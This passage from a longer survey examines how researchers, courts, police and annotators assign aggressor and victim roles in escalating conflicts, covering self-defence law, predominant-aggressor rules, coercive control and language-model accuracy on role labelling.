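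These results are limited evidence for either side, because the 220 acts include interventions. A friend who pulls the same man back ten times produces strong repetition without harming anyone, and a man who shoves such a friend away counts as a recent target who acts next. Lakdawala and colleagues interpret the 1.20 as a sign that targets return the violence, but the measure doesn't depend on whom the targets act toward. Their software can measure the exact pattern in question, an act from j to i followed at once by one from i to j, but their model of this fight doesn't include that measure.

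The running totals also have a problem with blows. They weight each act by its duration raised to the power of 0.25, so a 16-second hold counts twice as much as a one-second hold. Taken literally, the formula gives no weight to the seven acts recorded with zero duration, so a punch would add nothing to reciprocity. The recency measures don't have this problem because they use only the time since the last act.

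A better test would use only harmful acts, include the measure for immediate reversals, and cover many fights, since one fight can't show what is typical.

### Victims who moved first

It is hard to establish how often roles change during a conflict, partly because studies count different things.

Wolfgang classed 26 percent of killings as victim-precipitated, meaning that the victim had used force first. In each of these, the direction of the violence must have reversed at least once before the death. The figure is a minimum for killings with a reversal because it leaves out cases in which the killer struck first, the victim hit back and the killer struck again, which contain two reversals.

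Ganpat, Van der Leun and Nieuwbeerta (2017), in *Violence Unfolding*, coded the order of acts in 160 Dutch court cases from 2000 to 2009, each with one convicted offender and one victim. Half were killings and half were attempted killings. The researchers divided each case into up to five scenes and recorded up to ten acts, whether verbal, non-verbal, physical or involving a weapon.

The victim made the first move in 51 percent of the killings and 45 percent of the other cases. When a man killed another man in an argument, the victim made the first move in 60 percent of cases. These figures are much higher than Wolfgang's. However, a first move here can be an insult, while Wolfgang required a blow or a weapon.

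Because a court decided who the offender was and the researchers recorded who did what, the acts can be compared with the whole-case labels. Adding up the acts by offenders and victims gives:

| Acts counted | By the offender | By the victim | Victim's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All acts | 366 | 217 | 37% |
| Physical acts and acts with a weapon | 301 | 122 | 29% |
| Acts with a weapon only | 186 | 27 | 13% |

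If every act were harmful, naming the convicted person as the perpetrator would be wrong for 37 percent of the acts. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the victims' acts were attempts to resist. The label is also more often right for more serious acts, as one would expect if courts convict people mainly for the worst thing they did.

These cases probably contain fewer reversals than ordinary fights, since each ended with one person killing or trying to kill the other. Recording at most ten acts per case also leaves out some exchanges. The average case had four or five recorded acts, compared with 220 in the Amsterdam fight. Ganpat and colleagues tried to limit the bias in offenders' accounts by preferring forensic reports and other expert evidence when sources conflicted.

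Felson and Steadman used a similar method in an older study, *Situational Factors in Disputes Leading to Criminal Violence*. They took the agents, acts and targets from official reports on 155 homicides and assaults that had led to imprisonment. Offenders tended to be more aggressive when victims were aggressive, and aggressive victims were more likely to die. This suggests that retaliation is common, but a link between two people's levels of aggression doesn't show how often they switched roles.

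### People who were not in the original quarrel

The finding that 48 percent of active third parties had begun as main antagonists is easy to misread. Felson and colleagues, whom Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues quote, were counting cases rather than people, and wrote that in these cases "either the victim or offender interceded". The person who ended up as the victim or the offender had apparently stepped into somebody else's quarrel, and one of the people already quarrelling became the "third party".

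Suppose that C's punch at 0:31 in the invented fight kills B. C is then labelled the offender, B the victim and A the third party, although A was in the fight from the first second and C joined it to pull A away. All three labels are correct for the final act, but those for A and C are wrong for most of the fight.

The 48 percent figure therefore shows that people often move between fighting and intervening, at least in cases serious enough to be recorded as homicide or assault, but it doesn't measure how often targets hit back.

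### Reversals over months and years

Roles can also reverse between incidents. Thames Valley Police in England recorded 156 attacks between 2000 and 2016 by members of organised crime groups, acting alone or with others, on somebody in the same criminal circles. The count excludes domestic violence.

The victim had previously been violent toward someone in 89 of the attacks (57 percent), but toward one of the current attackers in only 6 (4 percent). In 17 (11 percent), one of the attackers had already attacked the same victim, so recorded repeat attacks within a pair were more common than recorded role reversals.

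Even so, after one person attacked another, the odds that the person attacked would later choose that attacker as a victim were an estimated 479 times as high. The odds that the attacker would choose the same victim again were an estimated 212 times as high. Both estimates are very uncertain because they rest on few cases. They can be this large because attackers had thousands of possible victims, hardly any of whom had a violent history with them. A past attack can therefore be a strong warning sign even if few attacks follow an earlier one between the same people.

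The police presumably never heard about many of the earlier attacks, particularly among people with good reasons to avoid the police, so the 4 percent is probably too low. Its contrast with the 57 percent still shows why "victims are often offenders" doesn't mean "victims often attack the people who attacked them".

### Fights that become one-sided

Some fights start as an exchange and end as a beating. In one of the phone videos that Weenink and colleagues analysed, two men argue in a McDonald's at a Chinese airport. The older man, "Gary", threatens the younger one, "Will", and keeps approaching him. Will holds up his arms, calls Gary "bro" and pushes him gently away. Gary grabs him, charges at him and throws him against a wall. Will then punches Gary in the head, pushes him into a corner and keeps hitting him while he is bent over and defenceless.

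Weenink and colleagues write that the roles reverse once Gary is subdued. If only clearly aggressive acts count, most of the recorded acts are Gary's against Will, followed by a late series of blows from Will to Gary. The reversal rate would be low, but labelling only Gary the perpetrator would omit the beating, and labelling only Will the perpetrator would omit that Gary spent most of the encounter trying to start a fight. If Will's gentle pushes also count, the same video has a high reversal rate.

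One way to handle such fights is to calculate the measures separately before and after the point when one party can no longer fight back. In the invented fight, C is holding A by 0:25. Before then, the three acts between A and B reverse direction at both transitions. From then on, B commits both acts, so a single label fits them perfectly.

The Dutch court cases show a similar pattern. Ganpat and colleagues numbered the acts in each case in order and divided each number by the total, so the second of four acts is at 0.5 and the last is always at 1. On average, victims' physical acts were at 0.55 and their acts with a weapon at 0.48, compared with 0.60 and 0.82 for offenders. Offenders therefore tended to use weapons near the end, while victims' acts came earlier. This is partly because the researchers chose cases that led to a conviction for killing or attempted killing, and such cases usually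 end with a serious act by the offender.

### When both partners use force

Researchers who study partner violence have argued for decades about how to interpret counts of violent acts. In questionnaires such as the Conflict Tactics Scales, people report how often they and their partner have pushed, slapped or punched each other. The results often indicate that both partners have used force, and some researchers conclude that much partner violence is mutual. Critics reply that a count of acts can equate a woman who pushes an attacker away with the man attacking her, and that it gives little information about injury, fear or control.

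The Dutch court cases support the critics on one point. The victim committed 38 percent of the two parties' acts in the 103 cases between two men, and 36 percent in the 57 cases in which a man attacked his female partner or former partner. These totals make a husband's attack on his wife look about as mutual as an argument between two men in a bar.

One of the partner cases shows how misleading that can be. A woman tells her partner she wants to end the relationship and he must leave the house. He pulls her back by the hair, threatens to kill her with a knife in his hand, knocks her to the ground and cuts her throat twice before two neighbours intervene and she escapes. She resists in all five scenes, for example by warding off the knife. The coding scheme has a category for physical acts by the victim but none for self-defence. If each act of resistance counts as an act against the man,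 the record switches direction repeatedly, as it would for a fistfight.

The order of events differs more than the totals. The killer made the first move in 57 percent of men's killings of female partners and 31 percent of killings of one man by another. Women who used physical force also tended to do so later in the sequence. Ganpat and colleagues note that earlier research on partner violence against women found no general "working agreement" to fight, because some of the women were trying to avoid violence.

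An act-by-act record can therefore answer part of the criticism if it marks which acts respond to an attack in progress. An analyst can then calculate the reversal rate with and without those acts. No reversal rate can measure fear and control, which may depend on threats made months earlier or on who holds the money, so projects on partner violence also need information about the relationship as a whole.

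### How to compare the two kinds of label directly

The Dutch study comes close to a direct comparison because it has both a fixed label for each person and a sequence of acts for the same cases. But the fixed labels come from convictions, so they don't show what annotators would have chosen. The published averages also don't give the order of acts in each case, so nobody can calculate a reversal rate from them.

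A direct test would start with a sample of conflicts chosen without regard to whether roles changed, so that it includes one-sided attacks. With 200 conflicts, researchers could estimate the share that contain at least one reversal to within about seven percentage points. For each conflict, one group of annotators would give each person a whole-case label, with "both" as an option. A different group would label the acts, because listing the acts might change an annotator's opinion of the whole.

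It would not be enough to check which labels record more reversals. A whole-case label can't record any, so the acts would win before the test began. The researchers need questions that either kind of label could answer well or badly, such as:

- Who used force first, and who used it against someone no longer fighting? A separate panel could settle the correct answers by replaying the footage and using interviews where possible.
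- Who will act next? Annotators would label only the first part of each fight, and the researchers would test how well the labels predict the rest.
- Do the two kinds of label lead to the same conclusion in a study of, say, whether people are more violent when their friends are watching?

Whole-case labels and act labels could score similarly on the prediction test. After the first three acts of the invented fight, the best whole-case label is "perpetrator: A", because A has committed two of them. It predicts that A will commit the next two harmful acts between the pair, but B commits both, a punch and then a kick. A simple rule based on act labels, that the last target acts next, correctly predicts the punch but not the kick. In a fight with strong repetition, the whole-case label could easily do better than this rule.

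The video workers whom Yoshida and colleagues timed needed three to five times as long to mark every action as to label a whole video. In the time it takes to code 200 fights act by act, a team might therefore label 600 or more as whole cases. The larger sample could give a better estimate of how common one-sided attacks are, even if some of its labels are wrong. It wouldn't help explain what makes a target hit back, because whole-case labels don't record the moment when that happens.

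## Turning act labels into a verdict on the whole case

A court, a school or a website moderator usually has to decide who was responsible for a conflict, and a table of acts doesn't settle that by itself. Somebody has to choose an aggregation rule, which is a rule for combining the labels of separate acts into one verdict. Here are six such rules applied to the invented fight between A, B and C:

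| Who is responsible? | What the table of acts shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever commits the first hostile act | A's insult at 0:00 | A |
| Whoever first uses physical force | B's shove at 0:10 | B |
| Whoever commits the most harmful acts | B 3, A 2, C 1 | B |
| Whoever has the highest total severity | B 9, A 4, C 3 | B |
| Whoever commits the gravest act | B's kick (severity 4) | B |
| Anyone who commits an act of severity 3 or more | A's punch, B's punch and kick, C's punch | A, B and C |

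Four rules name B alone, but three of them are not independent of each other. The rules based on number, total severity and gravest act all depend on B's last punch and the kick. If the record stopped at 0:20, these three would name A instead, while the rule about first force would still name B.

The last rule is the only one here that can hold more than one person responsible, but its result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of severity 4, only B is responsible. With a threshold of 3, C is as responsible as B, although C may have thrown the punch to stop B from kicking A again.

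### Adding up severity scores

The severity scores are ordinal, so their order is meaningful but the distances between them may not be. A kick to a person on the ground scores 4 and an insult scores 1. Adding the scores therefore treats the kick as equal to four insults, although nobody has shown that it is four times as bad, and five insults outweigh it. If the four levels scored 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, their ranking would be the same, but the kick would outweigh the five insults.

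An analyst can check whether this problem affects a particular verdict by pairing the two sides' acts. In the invented fight, A's insult pairs with B's shove, and A's punch with B's punch. B's act is at least as severe in each pair, and B's kick is left over, so B's total is higher than A's on any scale that keeps the ranking and gives every act a positive score.

The size of the gap is much less certain. A's share of the pair's points is 31 percent on the original scale, but would be 14 percent with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 20, and 38 percent with scores of 10, 11, 12 and 13. An analyst can reasonably report that B did more harm than A, but not that A was 31 percent responsible.

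### Why the order of acts matters in law

The jury in a criminal trial considers whether a particular use of force was lawful given what had just happened, rather than adding up points. *Justification*, the New York courts' model jury instruction for self-defence cases, explains how this works in that state.

People may use physical force if they reasonably believe they need it to defend themselves or somebody else against unlawful force that another person is using or about to use. An "initial aggressor", the first person to use physical force or threaten its imminent use, normally can't claim this defence. Insults don't make someone an initial aggressor, and neither does striking first if they reasonably believe that a punch is coming.

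Applied to the invented fight, the instruction would probably lead to these answers, although a real jury might see some of the acts differently:

| Act | What the jury would need to decide | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A insults B | Did A also threaten force? | No, so A is not the initial aggressor |
| 2. B shoves A | Did B reasonably expect A to attack? | No, so B is the initial aggressor |
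| 3. A punches B | Did A reasonably expect more force from B? | Unclear |
| 4. C pulls A away | Was C protecting B, and did C know that B had started the violence? | Unclear |
| 5. B punches A while C holds A | Was A still a threat? | Probably not, so the punch is unlawful |
| 6. B kicks A on the ground | Was A still a threat? | No, so the kick is unlawful |
| 7. C punches B | Did C reasonably expect B to hurt A again? | Possibly, so the punch may be lawful |

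The threshold rule treated C the same as B, but under this instruction C might have done nothing wrong. The order of acts also matters more here than when severity scores are totalled. If A's punch had come before B's shove, the totals would still be 9 to 4, but A would be the initial aggressor and the shove could be self-defence.

The right to use force can end partway through a fight. The instruction cites a case in which a police officer lawfully shot and disarmed an attacker, then fired again five seconds later and killed him. There was enough evidence to charge the officer with reckless manslaughter. A record divided into ten-second slices could have put both shots under one label.

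Two people can both be initial aggressors in the same fight. *People v Valentin* (2017), from New York's highest court, concerns who was the initial aggressor in the use of deadly force specifically. According to *People v. Caselnova*, another New York decision, one person can be the initial aggressor for ordinary force and someone else for a different level of force. If A had answered B's shove by pulling a knife, B could have been the initial aggressor for ordinary force and A for deadly force.

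New York also denies the defence to people who fight by agreement, unless the law specifically authorises the fight. Such an agreement resembles Luckenbill's "working agreement" to settle a quarrel by violence. If a jury decided that A and B had agreed to fight, neither could claim self-defence for the force they agreed to use.

### Provocation and withdrawal

Provocation can affect a verdict in two ways. Under Wisconsin statutes, people who provoke an attack through unlawful conduct normally lose the right to defend themselves against it. They keep that right if the attack makes them reasonably fear death or great bodily harm, but they may use deadly force only after trying every other reasonable way to escape. Provocation can also reduce the guilt of the person who reacts to it, from first-degree to second-degree intentional homicide, if it would make an ordinary person lose self-control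 completely. An insult like A's would probably not meet that standard.

Wisconsin also requires force to be proportionate. People may use only as much as they reasonably believe necessary, and deadly force only to prevent death or great bodily harm. A count of acts can't show whether force was proportionate, because a shove and a stabbing each count as one act.

Someone who has lost the right of self-defence can regain it by withdrawing. In Wisconsin, the person must withdraw in good faith and give the opponent adequate notice. LexPlug's summary of the American case *Brazzil v. State* describes how withdrawal can divide one conflict into two. Brazzil provoked a fight with a man named Matthews, but then disarmed him, let him run to safety and said he would not shoot him in the back. When Matthews came back minutes later to resume the fight, he became the aggressor in a second conflict, and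 Brazzil could claim self-defence. The trial court had wrongly treated both conflicts as one continuous fight.

According to a presentation by the University of North Carolina School of Government, an aggressor can also be someone who keeps pursuing a fight the other person wants to leave. Codebooks for such cases therefore need labels for backing away, surrendering and announcing that the fight is over, which a list of only harmful acts would omit.

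Canadian courts use a more flexible test. The *Criminal Code* lists factors for deciding whether a defensive act was reasonable, including the person's role in the incident, the proportionality of the response, the size and age of those involved, and the history of their relationship.

*R. v. Khill* (2021) concerns how far back the "role in the incident" goes. Peter Khill heard someone breaking into his truck at night, went outside with a shotgun and killed Jonathan Styres, who he thought was about to shoot him. A jury acquitted him. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for a new trial because the judge had not told the jury to consider Khill's conduct throughout the incident, including his going outside when he could have called the police or shouted from the window. The court in *Barnes v. Felix* also required looking beyond the final seconds.

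Civil courts can also divide responsibility, and in much of the United States juries do this in percentages, a system known as comparative fault. If the jury finds an injured person 30 percent at fault for a $10,000 loss, that person receives $7,000. In many states, people who are mostly at fault receive nothing. The system developed mainly for accidents, and many courts do not let someone who deliberately hit another person use it to pay less. A's 31 percent of the severity points is not A's percentage of fault. A jury judges conduct and can take self-defence into account, but a punch gets the same severity score whether or not it was defensive.

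### Rules for finding the predominant aggressor

Police often have to reach a provisional verdict within minutes. If they find both partners injured or accusing each other, they may arrest both, which is called a dual arrest. In *A 10-Year Study of the Impact of Intimate Partner Violence Primary Aggressor Laws*, Hirschel, McCormack and Buzawa (2021) describe an increase in dual arrests as the main unintended consequence of policies that made arrest the preferred response to partner violence.

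Many US states therefore tell officers to look for one predominant aggressor, also called the primary, principal or dominant aggressor. BWJP's *Predominant Aggressor Statutes* counts 35 jurisdictions with such provisions. California defines the dominant aggressor as "the most significant, rather than the first, aggressor", according to Alliance for HOPE's *California Strangulation Legislation*, and so rejects the first rule in the table. Mississippi's definition also includes the person who poses the most serious ongoing threat, according to BWJP's state-by-state guide, *Domestic Violence Arrest Policies* (2023).

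Officers have to consider more than the acts they can reconstruct. The New York factors come from Alliance for HOPE's *New York Strangulation Legislation*.

| Factor | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Not listed | How badly each person is hurt compared with the other |
| Threats | Threats that create fear of physical injury | Past or present threats of future harm |
| History | Domestic violence between the two people | Any history of domestic violence that the officer can reasonably discover |
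| Self-defence | Whether either person acted in self-defence | Whether either person acted defensively |
| Purpose of the law | Protecting victims from continuing abuse | Not listed |

Suppose A and B were partners and police arrived just after the kick. A would probably have the worse injuries, and B's last two acts were not defensive, which suggests that B was the predominant aggressor. But if A had beaten B regularly for years, the officers might decide that A was. The table of acts doesn't include that history because it covers only half a minute.

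Dual arrests are less common where police have a primary-aggressor law or policy. Hirschel, Buzawa and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining the Prevalence, Context, and Consequences of Dual Arrest*, found a dual arrest rate of 2 percent among police agencies with such rules and 9 percent among those without. StopVAW (2018), a website about violence against women, describes a study of 3,078 incidents in which the rate was 8.6 percent in states with the rules and 19 percent in states without. Dual arrests made up nearly 14 percent of all incidents in that study, while the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, puts the rate at about 2 percent for domestic violence incidents generally. The difference between the two groups of states is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

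These comparisons don't prove that the laws caused the difference, because states that adopted them may also have trained their officers better. In the study of 3,078 incidents, officers in states with such a law were also about a third less likely to arrest anyone, so some of the fall in dual arrests may have come from officers arresting nobody.

A fall in dual arrests doesn't mean that officers are arresting the right person. If an officer arrests only the victim instead of both people, the dual arrest rate falls, but the verdict is worse. StopVAW warns that victims whom police misidentify may lose their housing, immigration rights or custody of their children, and may not qualify for a shelter. To test accuracy, researchers would need to compare arrests with a careful later review of each relationship.

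### A mathematical definition of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) propose a way to calculate responsibility from causes. They begin with the idea that an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This works for an election that a candidate wins 6–5, because each of the winner's six voters could have changed the result. In an 11–0 victory, however, no single vote makes a difference, so by this test no voter is a cause.

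Their solution is to ask how many other things would have to change before the act made a difference. If the smallest number is k, the act's degree of responsibility is:

1 / (k + 1)

In the 6–5 election, each of the winner's voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one voter became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. An act that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. Further conditions exclude acts that came too late, such as throwing a stone at a bottle that another stone has already broken.

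Suppose that A needs hospital treatment after B's shove, punch and kick, and that any two of those acts would have been enough to cause this. If one act is removed, each of the other two becomes necessary, so each act has k = 1 and a responsibility of 1/2. If the analyst instead treats B's whole attack as one event, that event has a responsibility of 1. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out that the definition applies to events, not people, so the choice of unit matters here too.

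In a group attack, the responsibility assigned to each act can shrink as the number of attackers grows. If three people kick A at the same moment and any one kick would have broken A's rib, each kick has a responsibility of 1/3. With ten attackers, the figure is 1/10. Few people would accept that joining a larger mob makes an attacker less guilty.

The measure can also give the same score to acts that deserve different judgements. Suppose B would not have shoved A without A's insult, and B's punch would not have knocked A down if C had not been holding A. An injury from the final kick then depends on A's insult, C's hold and B's kick. All three have a responsibility of 1, although only the kick was a serious attack.

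Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives open to each person, and acknowledge that moral questions require both. They do take account of knowledge through a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the responsibility a person should expect an act to have, averaged over the situations that the person thinks possible:

degree of blame = sum of (probability of each situation × responsibility in that situation)

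In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If C thought there was a one-in-five chance that B would use the hold to injure A, C's degree of blame for the injury would be 0.2. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what a person should have known. If B had already threatened to hit A as soon as somebody held A still, C should have expected the danger.

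Some evidence suggests that the responsibility measure resembles people's judgements. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted the responsibility participants assigned to each player better than two simpler models did. But miscounting triangles is quite different from hitting someone, and the experiment doesn't show how people treat self-defence or provocation.

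### What people decide about everyday conflicts

Large collections of everyday verdicts show how people judge whole cases without any official rule. Many come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their own lives and others vote on who was in the wrong.

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected 32,766 of these stories and 626,714 judgements. The forum allows voters to blame everyone or nobody. In a sample of the stories, the judgements were as follows:

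| Who is in the wrong | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| The author of the story | 29.8% |
| The other party | 54.4% |
| Everybody | 4.8% |
| Nobody | 8.9% |
| More information needed | 2.1% |

About 84 percent of the judgements blame only one side. This could be because most everyday conflicts have one clear wrongdoer, or because voters read only the author's account, which may leave out things the author did. The forum also asks whether the author was wrong, which encourages people to pick a side.

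The verdict doesn't always go against the person who performs the most obvious act. In one story, the author shuts the door on a salesperson before he can say anything. All seven voters blamed the salesperson, presumably for showing up uninvited. An annotator who recorded only that the author shut the door would label the author as agent and the salesperson as target, and couldn't explain the verdict from those labels.

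Some researchers reduce these judgements to two categories. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) combines "everyone" with "the author is wrong", and "no one" with "the author is not wrong". If Lourie and colleagues' sample were typical, about one in seven judgements in each combined category would be a verdict of shared blame or no blame. *Understanding Interpersonal Conflict Types and their Impact on Perception Classification* (Welch, Plepi and colleagues, 2022) kept only the verdicts that the author was or was not in the wrong, about 364,000 in all.

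Two categories are enough to study whether voters blame the author, but they are a poor choice for escalating conflicts, where shared blame is often the most plausible verdict. If B told the story of the invented fight on the forum, many voters would probably blame both A and B. The two-category version would record those votes the same way as votes that blamed B alone.

More people can also make a verdict harder to predict. Welch and colleagues trained software to predict individual voters' judgements. It was right 86.1 percent of the time for conflicts with the fewest people and 80.0 percent when more people took part. It was also more accurate on long-running conflicts (86.5 percent) than on single incidents (82.7 percent). The researchers suggest that longer conflicts provide more information and often involve somebody repeating the same behaviour.

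Lourie and colleagues keep the number of votes for each answer, which helps to show whether people really disagree. If one of two voters blames the author, the result is 50 percent. If 50 of 100 voters do, the result is the same, but the evidence of a real split is much stronger. The researchers' models can also distinguish a confident prediction that voters will divide evenly from uncertainty about which side they will choose.

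Neither dataset lists the acts in each story, so they can't show which aggregation rule voters prefer. Researchers could find out by labelling the acts in a few hundred stories and testing which rule best predicts the votes. They might find that voters care most about who started the conflict, or that one serious act outweighs everything before it.

### When counting acts makes control look mutual

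All the rules in the first table can fail badly when one person controls another. Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour in which someone dominates a partner through means such as threats, surveillance, isolation and control of money, and physical violence may be only a small part of it. The case against counting partners' violent acts is strongest here, because much of the control happens outside the incident that the annotators see.

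Suppose F has controlled G for two years. F keeps G's wages, reads G's messages, won't let G see friends and has twice threatened to kill G if G leaves. One evening, F says quietly, "Remember what I told you." G throws a cup at F, F shoves G, and G slaps F.

F's remark was a death threat, but only F and G know that. An annotator who has only a recording of that evening would probably label the remark harmless. With that label, G commits the first hostile act, the first use of force, and two of the three harmful acts. The annotator would then conclude that G is the aggressor, or at best that the violence is mutual.

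If G gives up seeing friends and never argues, F may no longer need to threaten G. The record would then contain fewer harmful acts as F's control grew stronger, so a low count could mean either that the relationship is peaceful or that one partner is frightened. If G started to resist, the number of harmful acts would rise, and many of the new ones would be G's.

In *People v T.P.* (2025), the New York Court of Appeals considered the case of a woman who had fatally stabbed her boyfriend after a long history of violence. She testified that he had raped and strangled her that night, and that she stabbed him once as he lunged at her. Several witnesses described earlier attacks, some involving strangulation, and a court order meant to protect her from him was still in force. A jury convicted her of manslaughter.

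The court ordered a new trial because the defendant's lawyer had not objected when the prosecutor repeatedly accused her of lying and falsely told the jury that she had never testified to fearing for her life. Judge Rivera supported a new trial for a different reason. In Rivera's view, the standard jury instruction could mislead jurors about how to use evidence that the dead man had previously attacked the defendant herself, rather than someone else. Judge Garcia objected that nobody in the case had asked for a new instruction. New York's model instruction changed that October and now explicitly covers earlier threats and violence against the defendant.

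The revised instruction still limits how jurors may use the history. If the defendant knew about the other person's violent past, jurors may consider whether that knowledge made the defendant's fear reasonable. They must not conclude that someone was the initial aggressor merely because that person had been violent before. But they may consider the dead person's earlier threats against the defendant when deciding who was the initial aggressor, even if the defendant never heard them. An annotator who leaves out the history therefore deprives the jury of evidence on both questions.

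Defenders of act-by-act labels can reply that nothing limits the record to one evening. Annotators can label acts across the whole relationship and give long-lasting ones a start and an end. For F and G, the record might look like this:

| Period | Agent | Act | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, continuing | F | Keeps G's wages | G | Bank records |
| Two years, continuing | F | Reads G's messages | G | G's account |
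| Eighteen months, continuing | F | Forbids G to see friends | G | A friend's account |
| Twice in the past year | F | Threatens to kill G | G | Text messages |
| The evening, first act | F | Refers to the earlier threats | G | Recording |
| The evening, second act | G | Throws a cup | F | Recording |
| The evening, third act | F | Shoves | G | Recording |
| The evening, fourth act | G | Slaps | F | Recording |

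With this record, the relationship no longer looks mutual, and the quiet remark makes sense as a reference to an earlier act. Canada's *Criminal Code* requires courts to consider such evidence, including earlier threats, earlier force and the history of the relationship. *Keeping Up Is Hard to Do*, a paper on a Canadian website for judges, quotes a ruling in which the court considered the "entire interaction" between two men, including what happened before they were thrown out of a bar.

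The reply only partly succeeds. Keeping G's wages for two years is one row, and so is a slap, so they would still be equal in a simple count. Analysts would need to consider how long an act lasted and what it prevented the other person from doing. Controlling money would also get a low score or none on a severity scale based on physical force.

Evidence is another difficulty, because many threats leave no text messages behind. F can list complaints about G too, and an annotator who doesn't know which partner is afraid may treat them as equivalent to G's. Labelling two years of a relationship would also take far more work than labelling one fight.

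Fear and dependence are also conditions rather than acts, so the table has to be read alongside a separate assessment of the relationship. That assessment has to cover whether G could leave safely and whether F has ever changed plans out of fear of G. Without those answers, nobody should use act counts from a single incident to decide whether partner violence is mutual.

### What to keep beside the verdict

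A verdict is much easier to challenge or correct if the record shows how somebody reached it. The entry for the invented fight could look like this, with invented votes from ten judges:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | B is mainly responsible, and A shares some of the blame |
| Rule | Force against someone who is no longer a threat counts most |
| Decisive acts | B's punch at 0:25 and kick at 0:28 |
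| Verdicts under other rules | First hostile act: A. Severity 3 or more: A, B and C |
| Votes | Six for B alone, three for A and B, one for "not enough information" |
| Period covered | 0:00 to 0:31, with no information about earlier contact |
| Unresolved questions | Did A expect another shove? Why did C punch B? |

The entry should keep the full table of acts, including interventions, attempts to leave and the source for each claim. Anyone who prefers a different rule can then apply it without coding the fight again. If evidence later emerges that A had threatened B the previous week, the judges can add the threat and vote again.

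Some US states already require police to keep this kind of information. According to BWJP's guide, Massachusetts officers who arrest both partners must explain their grounds in a detailed written report. Mississippi officers must document their findings if they decide there was more than one principal aggressor. In Connecticut, an officer who has grounds to arrest both people can arrest just the dominant aggressor and submit a report on what the other person did.

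## How accurately language models assign roles

Labelling the acts is most of the work in compiling an act-by-act record of a conflict, and a language model can label text much faster than a person. Whether the labels are good enough depends on the task, which may be to name the role an article gives a party at one point in the text or to follow that party's role through a whole conflict. The best-documented scores are for the first task.

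### One mention at a time

Mahmoud and colleagues tested two models on their news corpus. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, by training it further on the annotators' labels. They gave the other model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, only instructions.

XLM-R's accuracy on the three main roles (protagonist, antagonist and innocent) depended on how much text came with each mention and on which labels the researchers used for training:

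| Text supplied | Trained on main roles | Trained on the 22 finer roles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 60% | 72% |
| Paragraph | 74% | 75% |
| Sentence | 72% | 75% |

The low score for whole documents doesn't prove that context hurts performance. XLM-R accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the articles average 455 words, so the model probably never received the end of many of them.

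Another problem is that the model's input contains the party's name, the article's title and the text, but not the position of the mention. Suppose an article presents Russia as a guardian in one paragraph and as a victim in another. If the text is the whole article, the inputs for the two mentions are identical, so the model has to assign both the same role. If the text is only the paragraph containing the mention, the inputs differ and the roles can too. For research on changing roles, being able to label the mentions differently matters more than a few points of accuracy.

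When Mahmoud and colleagues asked GPT-4o for both levels of role at once, it got 70 percent of the main roles right and scored a micro-F1 of 0.38 on the finer ones. Micro-F1 counts every label equally, so common roles dominate it. XLM-R, when trained on the finer roles and given paragraphs, did better, with 75 percent and 0.42. But GPT-4o scored higher on macro-F1 (0.31 against 0.24), which gives every role the same weight. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that XLM-R had too few training examples of the rare roles.

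Far stronger models have replaced GPT-4o since then, so its scores are now mainly useful for comparing methods.

### The SemEval-2025 competition

In the competition that used the enlarged corpus, 35 teams submitted systems for assigning roles. The official measure was the exact match ratio, the share of mentions for which a system gives exactly the right finer roles. If the annotators chose both "guardian" and "peacemaker", a system that answers only "guardian" gets no credit. Piskorski and colleagues report these results:

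| Language | Best team | Exact match | Annotators' agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | DUTIR | 59% | 0.47 |
| Russian | DUTIR | 57% | 0.44 |
| Bulgarian | PATeam | 52% | 0.73 |
| Hindi | QUST | 47% | 0.49 |
| English | DUTIR | 41% | 0.46 |

Random guessing scored about 5 percent. Differences in scores between languages didn't match differences in annotator agreement. Bulgarian annotators agreed far more than the others, but the best systems scored higher in Portuguese and Russian than in Bulgarian.

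All three winning teams combined several models. *DUTIR at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) describes translating the articles into English to get more varied training data and fine-tuning several models. Another model, GLM-4-Plus, then combined their answers. The system came only eighth in Hindi. Sun, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *PATeam at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, cut redundant text from each article to focus on the party in question, and combined the answers of five models by vote. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Team QUST at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, also used a vote among their three best models.

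The systems were much better at main roles than at finer ones. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) lists both scores for the top six English systems:

| Team | Main role correct | Exact match on finer roles |
|---|---|---|
| DUTIR | 95% | 41% |
| PATeam | 89% | 38% |
| DEMON | 92% | 37% |
| gowithnlp | 94% | 37% |
| TartanTritons | 72% | 36% |
| Fane | 89% | 34% |
| Random guessing | 29% | 4% |

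Fane's system was zero-shot, meaning it relied on instructions without training on the corpus. Its exact scores were 89.4 percent and 34.5 percent. The official entry used OpenAI's o1 model. With better prompts, the cheaper GPT-4o later reached 34.9 percent, getting about one more of the 234 English test mentions right.

The gap also appears in languages other than English. *DEMON at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (Fenu, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2025) reports averages of 84 percent and 41 percent across the five languages. For Hindi, *BERTastic at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (Mahmoud, Xie and Nakov, 2025) reports 78 percent and 44 percent.

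This gap is unsurprising, since there are 22 finer roles and people disagree about them too. But it limits how conflict researchers can use the labels. "Instigator" and "tyrant" are both antagonists, so a system that is reliable only for main roles can't show whom an article blames for starting the fight.

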